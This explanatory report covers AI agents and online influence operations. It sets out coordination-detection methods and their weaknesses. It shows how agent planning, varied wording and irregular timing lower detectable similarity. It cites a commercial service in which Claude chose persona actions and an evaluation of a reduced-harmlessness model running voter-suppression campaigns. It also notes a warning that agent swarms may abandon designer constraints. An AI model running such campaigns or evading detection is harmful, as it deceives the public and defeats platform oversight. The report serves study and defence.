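# How AI agents make online influence operations harder to detect, and what the evidence shows

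## What influence operations and AI agents are

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms hired by clients all run such operations. Much of the work now happens on social media, where operators create accounts with personas, which are invented identities with a biography, a set of views and a writing style. Accounts that have no part in the campaign are called organic accounts. People run these accounts on real platforms, though simulated people may run them in laboratory experiments.

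Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acts against a related category it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together under false identities to mislead others about who they are. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) stresses that investigators judge the deception, regardless of the content. This rule can therefore apply to a network that posts only accurate news under invented names, but not to a person who posts falsehoods under their own name. By Meta's count, such networks have targeted at least 135 countries since the company began reporting on them.

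The terms "influence operation" and "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" overlap, and people often use them as synonyms. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, Meta's representatives defined both as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate with fake accounts at its centre. Meta has since changed its wording. An earlier version of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate"; the current version requires only false identities at the centre of the operation and adversarial methods of avoiding detection or appearing authentic. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is therefore defined by its method, not by the aim that defines an influence operation.

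Coordination alone does not prove that a campaign is an influence operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) distinguishes intentional coordination from collective behaviour that emerges on its own, which is common in real movements. For example, Germans used the hashtag #allesindenArm to urge one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They openly shared a goal, but Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) found in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* that they posted the same messages at the same time about as rarely as random users did.

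### Troll farms and bots

Before language models, an operator who wanted convincing personas had to pay people to write them. An office of such people is called a troll farm, and the best known is the Internet Research Agency of St Petersburg. Much of the public detail about its staffing consists of allegations in an indictment by the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018). According to the grand jury, the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation. By July 2016, more than eighty of them worked on the operation aimed at Americans. They wrote in day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays so that the personas could post about them on the right days. The agency's monthly budget passed $1.25 million in September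 2016, but this also paid for work aimed at Russians and at other countries.

The personas were specialised. In *Troll Factories*, Warren and Linvill sorted the agency's Twitter accounts into five types: right troll, left troll, news feed, hashtag gamer and fearmonger. Accounts of the same type behaved consistently, while the types differed in their daily habits and their response to outside events.

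Hired writers, however, often copy posts instead of writing new ones. Schoch and colleagues explain this with what political scientists call the principal–agent problem. The organiser wants original and varied posts, but the employee wants to get through the shift, and the organiser cannot easily check how much effort went into each persona. Across the campaigns that Twitter had disclosed by early 2021, together with one by the South Korean secret service, an average of 74% of the accounts posted or reshared identical messages close together in time. Such behaviour was negligible among ordinary users. The campaign accounts also posted during office hours and went quiet at weekends.

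Bots, accounts run by simple programs, were a cheap alternative to human writers. Early bots did little except post automatically, and *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes them as easy to spot because they posted so much. In 2011, a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands by setting up Twitter accounts that posted gibberish. People had no reason to follow these accounts, so most of their followers were bots designed to expand their own networks.

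Bots became harder to spot even before modern language models. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves. The first bots, until about 2011, had few contacts and bare profiles. Those in the second wave had fuller profiles and no longer kept repeating one message. From 2016, a third wave used stolen names and photographs and posted occasional malicious messages among many neutral ones. In one experiment, technically adept social media users recognised the older bots 91% of the time and the newer ones 24% of the time. A single account could already pass for a person, but it was still expensive to run many accounts that each posted original messages.

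### What the 2016 campaign achieved

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US presidential election is the usual point of comparison for operations of this older kind. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and that there were no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. These figures come from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which gives a more detailed and slightly different account.

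Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Americans in several rounds between April 2016 and the election, all of whom shared their Twitter account details. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and identified those from accounts on Twitter's list of foreign operations. They counted each such post as an exposure, whether or not the respondent read it. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and ten per cent accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

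The researchers compared each person's answers before and after. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in views on eight policy issues, in perceived polarisation or in voting behaviour. For all but one of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. They estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in votes for Donald Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Schroeder and colleagues' term "turnout" is a loose paraphrase, because the study did not test turnout separately. It counted abstaining together with switching candidate and voting for a third party.

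This is good evidence that one campaign on one platform influenced few of the people it reached. The study was not an experiment, and it did not cover Facebook or the agency's images and videos. Eady and colleagues also say that public belief in the campaign's success led to mistrust of elections, an indirect effect that their data cannot measure.

The case also shows that an operation can be hard to detect without being persuasive. The agency's accounts were still reaching American feeds on election day, so the campaign had stayed hidden well enough to keep running, but it had no measurable effect on opinion. Persuasion doesn't require concealment either, since a signed party advertisement hides nothing and may win votes. This report considers only how hard operations are to detect.

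### From language model to agent

A language model takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. If someone asks it for a comment on a tax proposal, it writes one and stops. By itself, it keeps no record of the comment and cannot post it anywhere. An AI agent is a language model connected to memory and software tools so it can pursue a goal over many steps.

The memory is a store outside the model. Before each step, the surrounding software copies the relevant notes from it into the model's input, so an event from last week can affect a choice today. To plan, the model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and revises the list as things change. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a search engine or a web browser, which the model operates by writing commands that the surrounding software carries out. These parts work together in a loop. The result of each action comes back as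 new text, which the model uses to choose the next action, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. An agent booking a train ticket can find that the 9 o'clock is full, note this and try the 10 o'clock, without a programmer having written a rule for that case.

In an influence operation, memory would let an agent keep a persona's biography consistent from month to month, and the loop would let it reply to new messages from strangers. A campaign with many agents may also have an orchestrator, a program or model that sets the plan and passes guidance to the agents running the accounts.

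### Swarms, and what is not a swarm

For a whole group of such agents, Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm". Their definition in *Science* has five parts. A swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps lasting identities and memory;
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses;
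4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can deploy across platforms.

They contrast this with classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which gains visibility through "repetition, manual scheduling, and rigid scripts". The definition describes what the components could do together, not a system that anyone has caught. It is also difficult to apply, because four of the parts can leave traces in what accounts post, but the amount of human oversight does not. An investigator looking at two hundred accounts that each argue in a different voice cannot tell from the posts whether a team of agents or twenty employees with a chatbot are running them.

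*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper by a partly overlapping team (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), loosens the definition. It requires "some degree of operational autonomy" rather than minimal oversight, does not require activity on several platforms, and treats the remaining properties as matters of degree. More usefully, it ranks the uses of AI in levels, which helps distinguish three things that news coverage and research tend to conflate.

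The simplest is AI-assisted writing. People decide what to post and where, and use a model to draft, translate or reword it. Next come centrally managed synthetic personas: many accounts with distinct identities put out aligned content, but human operators still direct them. The personas can be elaborate. Meta has found some with AI-made photographs and videos of the same fictitious person, backed by AI-written biographies and research articles. An autonomous swarm differs in who makes the decisions, because the agents themselves respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate with one another under reduced supervision. (The ladder has a further and openly speculative rung, on which agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.)

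An operation does not move up this ladder by producing more content or more polished content. A large number of AI-written articles is not a swarm, and neither is a set of fake accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule. There is now abundant evidence that operators use AI, but it does not show that they use swarms. The October 2026 paper on Africa finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale.

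The same paper predicts that mixed operations will come first, partly because a model that writes grammatical sentences may not know how to persuade people in a particular place with its own history. Local collaborators supply that knowledge, along with accounts that other users already trust. In one such arrangement, which researchers call "cyborg propaganda", real people pass on centrally shaped AI text under their own names. Their accounts are hard to classify as organic, since the person is real but the message is not their own. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study, concludes that, as a result, neither the content nor the behaviour of a single account will reliably show whether its activity is organic or engineered.

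### Four abilities and the signals at stake

Investigators generally detect coordinated accounts by looking for activity so similar that independent users are unlikely to have produced it, according to Schroeder and colleagues in *Science*. Four abilities of AI agents threaten to reduce that similarity or hide it from investigators. Agents can plan, turning one goal into different actions for different accounts, which makes a common script harder to detect. They can adapt their tone to write one message in many styles, which leaves less duplicated text. They can post at irregular times, which makes it harder to detect synchrony, the tendency of centrally run accounts to act together. They can also coordinate across several platforms, which makes connected activity harder to detect because each company sees only what happens on its own service.

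How much AI agents weaken detection depends on the detection method. The *Science* article refers to "older detectors", and *TeleTwin* (2026), a study that simulates Telegram channels, makes a similar point about surface signals, such as many accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic at once. Employees who copy posts and simple bots produce these signals. In 2026, Meta judged that behavioural detection, which looks at what accounts do rather than what their posts say, remains effective against operations that use AI. The company found its latest networks through behavioural signals, network analysis and technical indicators (evidence from infrastructure, such as shared devices or web domains). Meta has first-hand evidence and unusually good access, but it can only describe the networks it caught.

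## How platforms and researchers detect coordinated accounts

Early detectors judged accounts one at a time. A typical detector learned from labelled examples of bots and people, then scored each new account on its profile and posts. This fails when every account in an operation looks ordinary by itself. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give the example that anyone might change their username, but a group of accounts that pass the same usernames among themselves is unlikely to be doing so by coincidence. The researchers also looked up bot scores for coordinated accounts in three Twitter datasets. In two of the three, most of these accounts had human-like scores, so a search for bots would have missed them.

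Platforms and researchers therefore moved from examining individual accounts to looking for groups of accounts that do the same rare things. Two unrelated users may both share a popular film trailer, but they are much less likely to share the same three little-known posts.

Platforms can also check technical indicators, such as shared devices, that outsiders never see. They publish little about how they combine this evidence, so most of what the public knows about how accurate detection is comes from researchers who have only the posts to work with.

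### From shared posts to a similarity network

Researchers mainly use similarity networks, which are graphs linking accounts that behave more alike than independent users should. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers and found that most methods build some version of this network.

Investigators first choose a trace, meaning a kind of action that the operation probably repeats across its accounts. Reshared posts are the most common choice. Others include links, hashtag sequences, similar wording, images and posting times. Investigators also exclude accounts with very little activity, because two accounts with a couple of reshares each can match by chance.

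Each remaining account then becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every post in the dataset. Each entry is the number of times the account reshared that post, so nearly all entries are zero.

Next comes a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which researchers borrowed from text search. It makes rare items count for more:

weight = count × ln(N/df)

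Here N is the number of accounts in the dataset and df is the number of accounts that shared the item. If every account shared an item, N/df is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the item no longer counts.

Finally, the investigator calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 0 if the accounts shared none of the same items and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

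To see what the weighting does, suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts. Account A reshares posts 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B reshares posts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C reshares posts 4, 6, 7 and 8. In total, 500 accounts reshared post 4, but only 5 reshared each of the other posts.

Without weighting, every reshared post counts as 1 and each vector has length 2. A and B have three posts in common, so their similarity is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. A and C have one in common, which gives 0.25.

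With weighting, post 4 gets ln(1,000/500) ≈ 0.69 and every other post gets ln(1,000/5) ≈ 5.30. The three rare posts that A and B share contribute 3 × 5.30² ≈ 84.2. A's vector is now about 9.20 long and B's about 10.60, so their similarity is 84.2 / (9.20 × 10.60) ≈ 0.86. A and C share only post 4, which contributes 0.69² ≈ 0.48. C's vector is as long as A's, so their similarity is 0.48 / (9.20 × 9.20) ≈ 0.006.

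| Pair | Posts in common | Unweighted similarity | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.006 |

The unweighted measure makes A and B look three times as similar as A and C, and the weighted one makes them look about 150 times as similar. Simple probability supports the weighting. Only 4 of the 999 accounts other than A reshared post 1, and the same is true of posts 2 and 3. If accounts chose posts at random, B would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of picking all three, while C would have a 1 in 2 chance of picking post 4.

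Researchers use this calculation widely. For example, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to simulated agents. Comparing wording requires a different first step, because two posts can be alike without being identical. A model turns each post into an embedding, and the investigator links accounts whose posts have similar embeddings.

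### Which links to keep

On a busy topic, many pairs of accounts share something, so investigators usually keep only a fixed percentage of the strongest links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% when they studied reshared posts, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* uses a top 1% cutoff for tweets about the 2019 British general election. These cutoffs are simple, but every dataset has a top 1%, even one with no campaign in it. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers typically choose these values arbitrarily, and that a cutoff suited to one dataset does not carry over to another.

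A more principled test uses a null model, which estimates how similar two accounts would be if they had no connection. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this as future work in 2020, and *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) implements it. The researchers list every time an account shared an item, then randomly shuffle who shared what, keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity the same. They compare each pair's real similarity with the similarities that shuffling produces for equally active accounts. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled values at least as high as the real one, so a low p-value means that random sharing would rarely produce such a similar pair.

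Their results show that a single cutoff misleads because a cosine similarity that is striking for two quiet accounts can be unremarkable for two busy ones. For two equally active accounts under random sharing, the median similarity rises from about 0.2 at ten shares each to above 0.9 at 500. Similarly, if two people each roll the same loaded die ten times, they may get quite different tallies, but after 500 rolls their tallies will be nearly proportional. In one comparison, two pairs of accounts had the same similarity, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9.

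*TeleTwin* describes the same problem on Telegram. When the researchers counted matching posts, large news channels ranked above the fake campaign they had planted in the data, because channels covering the same events publish many similar posts. The campaign stood out only after they divided the counts by how much the channels posted.

Null models can also flag accounts that act independently. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a cutoff of p < 0.01 could flag up to about 5,000 pairs even if none of the accounts were coordinated. Shuffling also treats everyone as choosing from the same pool of posts, when people actually choose according to their interests. Two supporters of the same party may follow the same politicians and reshare the same obscure posts, which would make them look far more alike than shuffled accounts even if they never coordinated.

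Once the weak links are gone, the remaining accounts fall into clusters, which people then examine. In a set of 2,945 accounts posting images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found three clusters totaling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The accounts in each cluster posted the same pictures unusually often, but this did not show whether the people behind them had lied about who they were.

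### How accurate the methods are

Pacheco and colleagues checked some of their clusters by hand to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated. Precision was high for accounts resharing posts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group targeted by disinformation. It was low in a search for cryptocurrency scams, because many of the synchronised accounts were advertising something else. Checking clusters by hand cannot measure recall, the share of all coordinated accounts that a method finds, because nobody knows how many the method missed.

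Twitter made recall easier to estimate by publishing the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed operations. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè et al., 2023) used 49 million of these posts, from 16 campaigns in six national groups: China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt with the United Arab Emirates. It compared about 9,700 campaign accounts with about 159,000 control accounts, whose users had discussed similar topics in the same periods.

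Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen organic one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers tested five traces, first with cutoffs from earlier studies and then with cutoffs tuned for the best result on this dataset.

| Trace | AUC with earlier cutoffs | AUC with tuned cutoffs |
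|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same reshared posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rapid resharing of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar wording | 0.47 | 0.52 |

These scores are poor for methods in common use. Even the scores in the tuned column overstate how well the methods would detect a new operation, because tuning requires labels that an investigator would not have.

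As the bottom row shows, similar wording was barely better than chance at separating these accounts from organic users, probably because organic users also write similar posts. The wording network included 90% of the Russian campaign accounts but did not distinguish them from everyone else. All the campaign accounts were active in 2020 or earlier, when operators mostly relied on employees and simple bots. An AI agent that varies its wording therefore weakens a signal that was already weak when used alone and in this form.

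Luceri and colleagues improved the results in two ways. First, they scored each account by its eigenvector centrality instead of the strength of its individual links. Eigenvector centrality is high when an account has links to many others that are themselves well connected. This helps because a campaign account tends to resemble much of its group, while an organic user may closely resemble one or two others by chance. The change raised precision by an average of 0.42, with about the same recall.

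Second, they fused the five networks, linking two accounts if any of the five traces linked them. No single trace worked for every campaign because the campaigns behaved differently. Reshared posts connected 94% of the Cuban campaign accounts but 58% of the Chinese ones, while shared links connected 77% of the Chinese accounts but 44% of the Cuban ones. The fused network included between 84% and 97% of the campaign accounts in every group. Ranking accounts by their centrality in this network gave an average AUC of 0.83.

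Detection improved again when the researchers trained a classifier on labelled accounts, using 128 numbers to represent each account's position in the fused network. The average AUC was 0.94 and precision was 0.96. When they pooled the data from all the countries, precision was 0.95 but recall was 0.70, so the classifier missed three in ten of the accounts that Twitter had caught.

Newer methods perform about as well. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) tests t-CANE, which builds networks of users and follows how their behaviour changes over time. t-CANE reached an AUC of 0.92 on a Chinese operation and 0.94 on an Iranian one, and consistently outperformed versions that ignored time. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Luceri and colleagues because the two studies used different sets of accounts.

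Some campaigns are still hard to detect. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) measures how much each account's behaviour changes over time. On this measure, the actions of accounts in one Venezuelan and one Ugandan campaign differed little from those of ordinary users. According to the paper, some campaigns employ real people, which makes their accounts harder to tell apart from ordinary ones.

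### False alarms

Genuine movements also act in bursts. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok urged one another to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and not turn up. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers did not use fake accounts. A similarity network does not show whether accounts are fake. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster Pacheco and colleagues found from hashtag sequences had 404 accounts. All had posted through an app that sent tweets calling for stricter gun laws, and many may have belonged to real people who had signed up for it. Share buttons on news websites have a similar effect because they fill in the same message for everyone who clicks.

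Researchers know little about how often detectors mistake real movements for operations. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that legitimate community activity lowered its classifier's performance. But Mannocci and colleagues found no work devoted to coordination that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless.

When campaign accounts are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly organic accounts. Suppose a detector catches 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of organic ones. In a test set of 10,000 accounts where one in ten belongs to a campaign, it catches 800 and wrongly flags 90, so about 90% of its flags are right. On a platform with a million accounts where one in a thousand belongs to a campaign, it also catches 800 but wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags are right. Test sets often contain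 a far larger share of campaign accounts than a platform would. In the Egyptian and Emirati data that Luceri and colleagues used, the share was 39%.

AUC hides this problem because it does not depend on how rare the campaign accounts are. *TeleTwin* planted a fictional campaign of ten channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels and looked for posts with similar meanings. The detector easily found the campaign when it pushed its message often. When the campaign was quieter and each channel wrote in its own voice, the AUC was still high, at 0.87. But on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, so an analyst who checked those ten first would have found almost nothing.

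At the cutoff that caught eight of the ten campaign channels, the detector also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels, and the error rate varied by political group. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The exact rates are uncertain because some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), but the pattern is plausible because channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another resemble a campaign. A platform that lowered its cutoff to catch quiet operations would put some communities at much greater risk of wrongful removal than others.

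### Labels from operations already caught

Researchers score a detector against labels called ground truth, which in this field mostly record what a platform found. Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts in its archive, as Luceri and colleagues acknowledge. If it looked for shared links, for instance, then operations that shared links would fill the archive, and a detector based on links would score well on it. Operations that Twitter missed would not appear at all. A recall of 0.70 therefore means that the detector found 70% of the accounts Twitter caught, which may be a much smaller share of those that existed.

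Control accounts can also be mislabeled. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin and colleagues (2024) built control groups from users who posted the same hashtags as the campaigns Twitter had identified. They warn that such a group may include other coordinated accounts, such as those a spammer runs to manipulate cryptocurrency prices. Because the labels count those accounts as organic, a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as producing false positives.

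Differences in how data are collected can also make a detector look better than it is. The control data used by Luceri and colleagues held at most 100 tweets per user for each operation, while the campaign data held every tweet. The Chinese data average roughly 2,700 tweets per campaign account and 46 per control account. Accounts that post more look more alike even when they share at random, so some of the measured difference between campaign and control accounts could come from how the data were collected. The researchers say that differences in activity may have affected their results.

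Much of the field depends on this one archive. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), for example, uses 26 of the datasets from Seckin and colleagues as its benchmark. Methods that learn without labels have the same problem, because researchers still need labels to test them. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tests such a method on a mix of ordinary tweets and tweets from Iranian and Russian accounts that Twitter had already removed.

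### Detectors tuned to past tactics

A detector trained on one operation may learn patterns specific to that operation instead of general signs of coordination. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured this with detectors that use accounts' posts, the way those posts spread, or both. They report F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The mean F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the detectors were trained and tested on operations by the same state actor, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when they were trained on one actor and tested on another.

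No operator in these archives was responding to the detectors, so deliberate evasion cannot explain the drop. The detectors had mostly learned what was particular to one actor. Trained classifiers with high scores may have the same limitation. Luceri and colleagues tested theirs by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the accounts, which left most members of the same campaigns in the training data. In a harder test, they trained on earlier years and looked for accounts that joined operations later. Precision was nearly perfect, and F1 passed 0.70 once the training data reached 2017. But the earlier and later accounts came from the same six national groups, so the test shows that a state's habits last for years without showing whether a detector can recognise a new actor.

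Similarity networks that need no training don't learn one state's vocabulary, but investigators still have to guess from past cases which trace an operation will repeat. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to start paraphrasing their posts with language models, so they compared hashtag sequences, which they thought would stay the same even in reworded posts. In tests by Luceri and colleagues, hashtag sequences connected 82% of the Cuban campaign accounts but only 17% of the Chinese ones.

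## Planning: one goal turned into the actions of many accounts

Detectors look for repetition, and influence operations have repeated themselves partly because variety took a lot of labor. A troll-farm manager can give every employee the same talking points in a minute, but writing a separate brief for each persona and updating it daily would require additional staff. Language models can write and update these briefs cheaply, so accounts can serve one goal without all doing the same things.

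### The loop: plan, act, observe, revise

A fictional operation aims to build a town's support for a new ring road. A planning model breaks the goal into stages, such as joining local conversations, drawing attention to traffic and later arguing for the road. It also assigns each account a persona, such as a commuter or a shopkeeper. The agent running each account receives the posts and replies visible to that account, then chooses whether to write, like, reshare or do nothing. Software records how people respond, and the planning model uses a summary of the responses to revise the next stage.

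This arrangement has an inner loop for each account, which may run many times a day, and an outer loop for the whole campaign, which may run once a week. Outsiders see only what the inner loops produce. The plan stays on the operator's computers, so investigators have to infer it from the accounts' behaviour.

The inner loop comes from well-known research unrelated to propaganda. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town that resembled a video game. Software stored each agent's experiences as short sentences and retrieved those most recent, important and relevant to the moment. A language model drafted a rough plan for each agent's day, split it into hours and then minutes, and changed it when something unexpected happened.

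The researchers gave one agent, a café owner, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. No program directed the other agents to attend. Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from 1 to 13, and 5 of the 12 invited guests came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but never planned to go. A goal can therefore spread among agents without a controller, though some may not act on it. The simulation also had no outer loop to measure the party's success and revise everyone's plans to improve the next one.

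Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can run a whole influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulation of several social media platforms, with tools for managing accounts, posting and tracking metrics. In one scenario the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Each campaign covered several weeks and included account bans and activity limits to test whether the model could adapt.

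Anthropic ran the test on a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training, because the fully trained version refused. At the highest difficulty, the median scores over eight attempts were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5. An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, took an earlier form of the test with different scoring. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that model's results, reports that it met 59.5% of the criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second, and needed people to direct most steps.

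One of Anthropic's risk thresholds covers models that can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic calls the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive because the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish levels of ability, and because Claude also played the users the campaign was trying to influence. The test is good evidence that a model can keep a long plan going despite obstacles, but much weaker evidence that the model's revisions would make a campaign work better on people.

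### Three ways to coordinate

In the simplest arrangement, a central orchestrator decides what each account should do. *IO Factory*, for instance, has a manager component that guides its simulated agents. Central control lets the operator redirect or stop the whole campaign at once, but it also makes every account depend on the same source of instructions.

At the other extreme, agents receive a shared goal and then act alone. There is no stream of commands to trace, but the agents may duplicate one another's work or drift from the goal, as the café owner's guests did. Orlando and colleagues used a simulation to test whether such agents still come to act alike.

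Human operators already use shared instructions instead of direct contact. In several operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people stored doctrine, approved sources and rules in files that the model read at each session. Those producing the content did not need to coordinate with or even know one another. But the files were a common element, since operators reused some almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

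Schroeder and colleagues expect a mixture of central and local control, in which agents adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. They argue that this blurs the line between a command structure and emergent group behaviour. They also warn that groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designer set, which could make them hard to control.

Schroeder and colleagues base their argument on what agents can do. They do not measure how the arrangements differ, so the traces in the table are inferences from how each arrangement works.

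| Arrangement | Who chooses an account's next action | What may remain visible | Main difficulty for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | One program, for all accounts | Accounts change direction together | One failure affects every account |
| Agents acting alone on a shared goal | Each agent | A persistent common aim and similar choices | Duplication and drift |
| Local action with periodic synchronisation | Each agent, within a plan that a central program updates | Separate behaviour between updates, joint shifts after them | Agents may stray between updates |

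An investigator would struggle to tell these arrangements apart from posts alone. Agents that never exchange a message may still behave alike if they all run on the same model with the same instructions, and an orchestrator may deliberately make its accounts behave differently from one another.

### What planning hides and what it leaves

When AI agents plan a campaign, the accounts no longer follow a fixed script. Suppose 100 accounts work for a client, and resharing any of 200 existing posts would help that client. Under a script, every account reshares the same ten posts, so any two accounts have an unweighted cosine similarity of 1. If each account instead picks ten of the 200 at random, two accounts will share an average of 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 posts, and their average similarity will be 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. The campaign still produces 1,000 reshares that help the client, but a detector that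 compares accounts two at a time would find very little similarity.

Real agents would probably not choose at random, because agents with the same model and brief may favour the same posts. If each account took five of its ten posts from the 20 most obvious choices and five from the other 180, the average overlap would rise to 5 × 5 / 20 + 5 × 5 / 180 ≈ 1.4 posts, and the similarity to about 0.14. That is nearly three times the figure for random choice, but still far below the figure for a script. How well planning hides coordination therefore depends on how differently the agents choose, which researchers can learn only from experiments or captured campaigns.

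Planning also makes roles less uniform. An investigator who had identified one of the Internet Research Agency's hashtag gamers knew roughly what the next would look like. A planner can give every account a different mixture of interests and change it later. It can also have new accounts post about ordinary subjects for months, which makes them less conspicuous than new accounts that all begin posting about one election. One commercial platform in Anthropic's 2026 report included a preparatory period for its fake accounts for this reason.

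However patient its operators are, an account's creation date stays the same. Another network in the same report had more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, when its operators were setting up their false news sites.

The shared objective is harder to remove, because a campaign needs its accounts to favour the same outcome. Investigators can look for accounts that rarely share the same posts but consistently benefit the same person or cause. But a candidate's genuine supporters do this too, so a common aim can only narrow the search.

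Sudden changes in what the accounts post are more informative. When the outer loop produces a new plan, accounts with little else in common may turn to a new subject or reverse their position within the same few days. Ordinary users also turn to new subjects together after a speech or a disaster, so the useful comparison is with organic accounts that hold similar views and saw the same news. A shift that appears only among the suspected accounts, with no public event to explain it, is difficult to attribute to chance. An orchestrator could stagger the change, but the campaign would then respond more slowly to events.

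Running many accounts from one controller also leaves evidence, much of it outside the posts. In the network with the false news sites, about 70 apparently independent sites ran on a single deployment, which let Anthropic link them to one operator account. Varying the articles does not hide this kind of connection. A platform may also notice accounts that stall together when their shared controller fails.

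### The 2025 influence-for-hire service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial service that managed more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and used a model to make some of these decisions. The service worked for clients in several countries, all outside the United States, and promoted different political narratives for each. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm any link to a government.

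The operator gave each account a persona with a political alignment. Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, in line with the client's objectives. For comments, Claude could write the text in the appropriate language. It also helped keep each persona consistent across platforms, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

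The option to ignore a post matters for detection because a simple bot that reacts to every post containing a keyword produces a regular pattern, which a group of such bots repeats. A persona that ignores most posts and responds to those that suit its stated views looks more selective, and two personas with different views have less reason to respond to the same post. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with organic accounts, so we cannot tell from this case how much harder these accounts were to find with a similarity network. It found the operation by analysing conversations with Claude, where it could see the decisions for the different personas together.

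Anthropic says that the service engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. It used a little over 100 fake accounts, so that is hundreds of authentic accounts for each fake one. The figure covers the accounts the operation reached out to, and doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, but the operator appears to have wanted sustained contact and the promotion of moderate political views more than a large audience.

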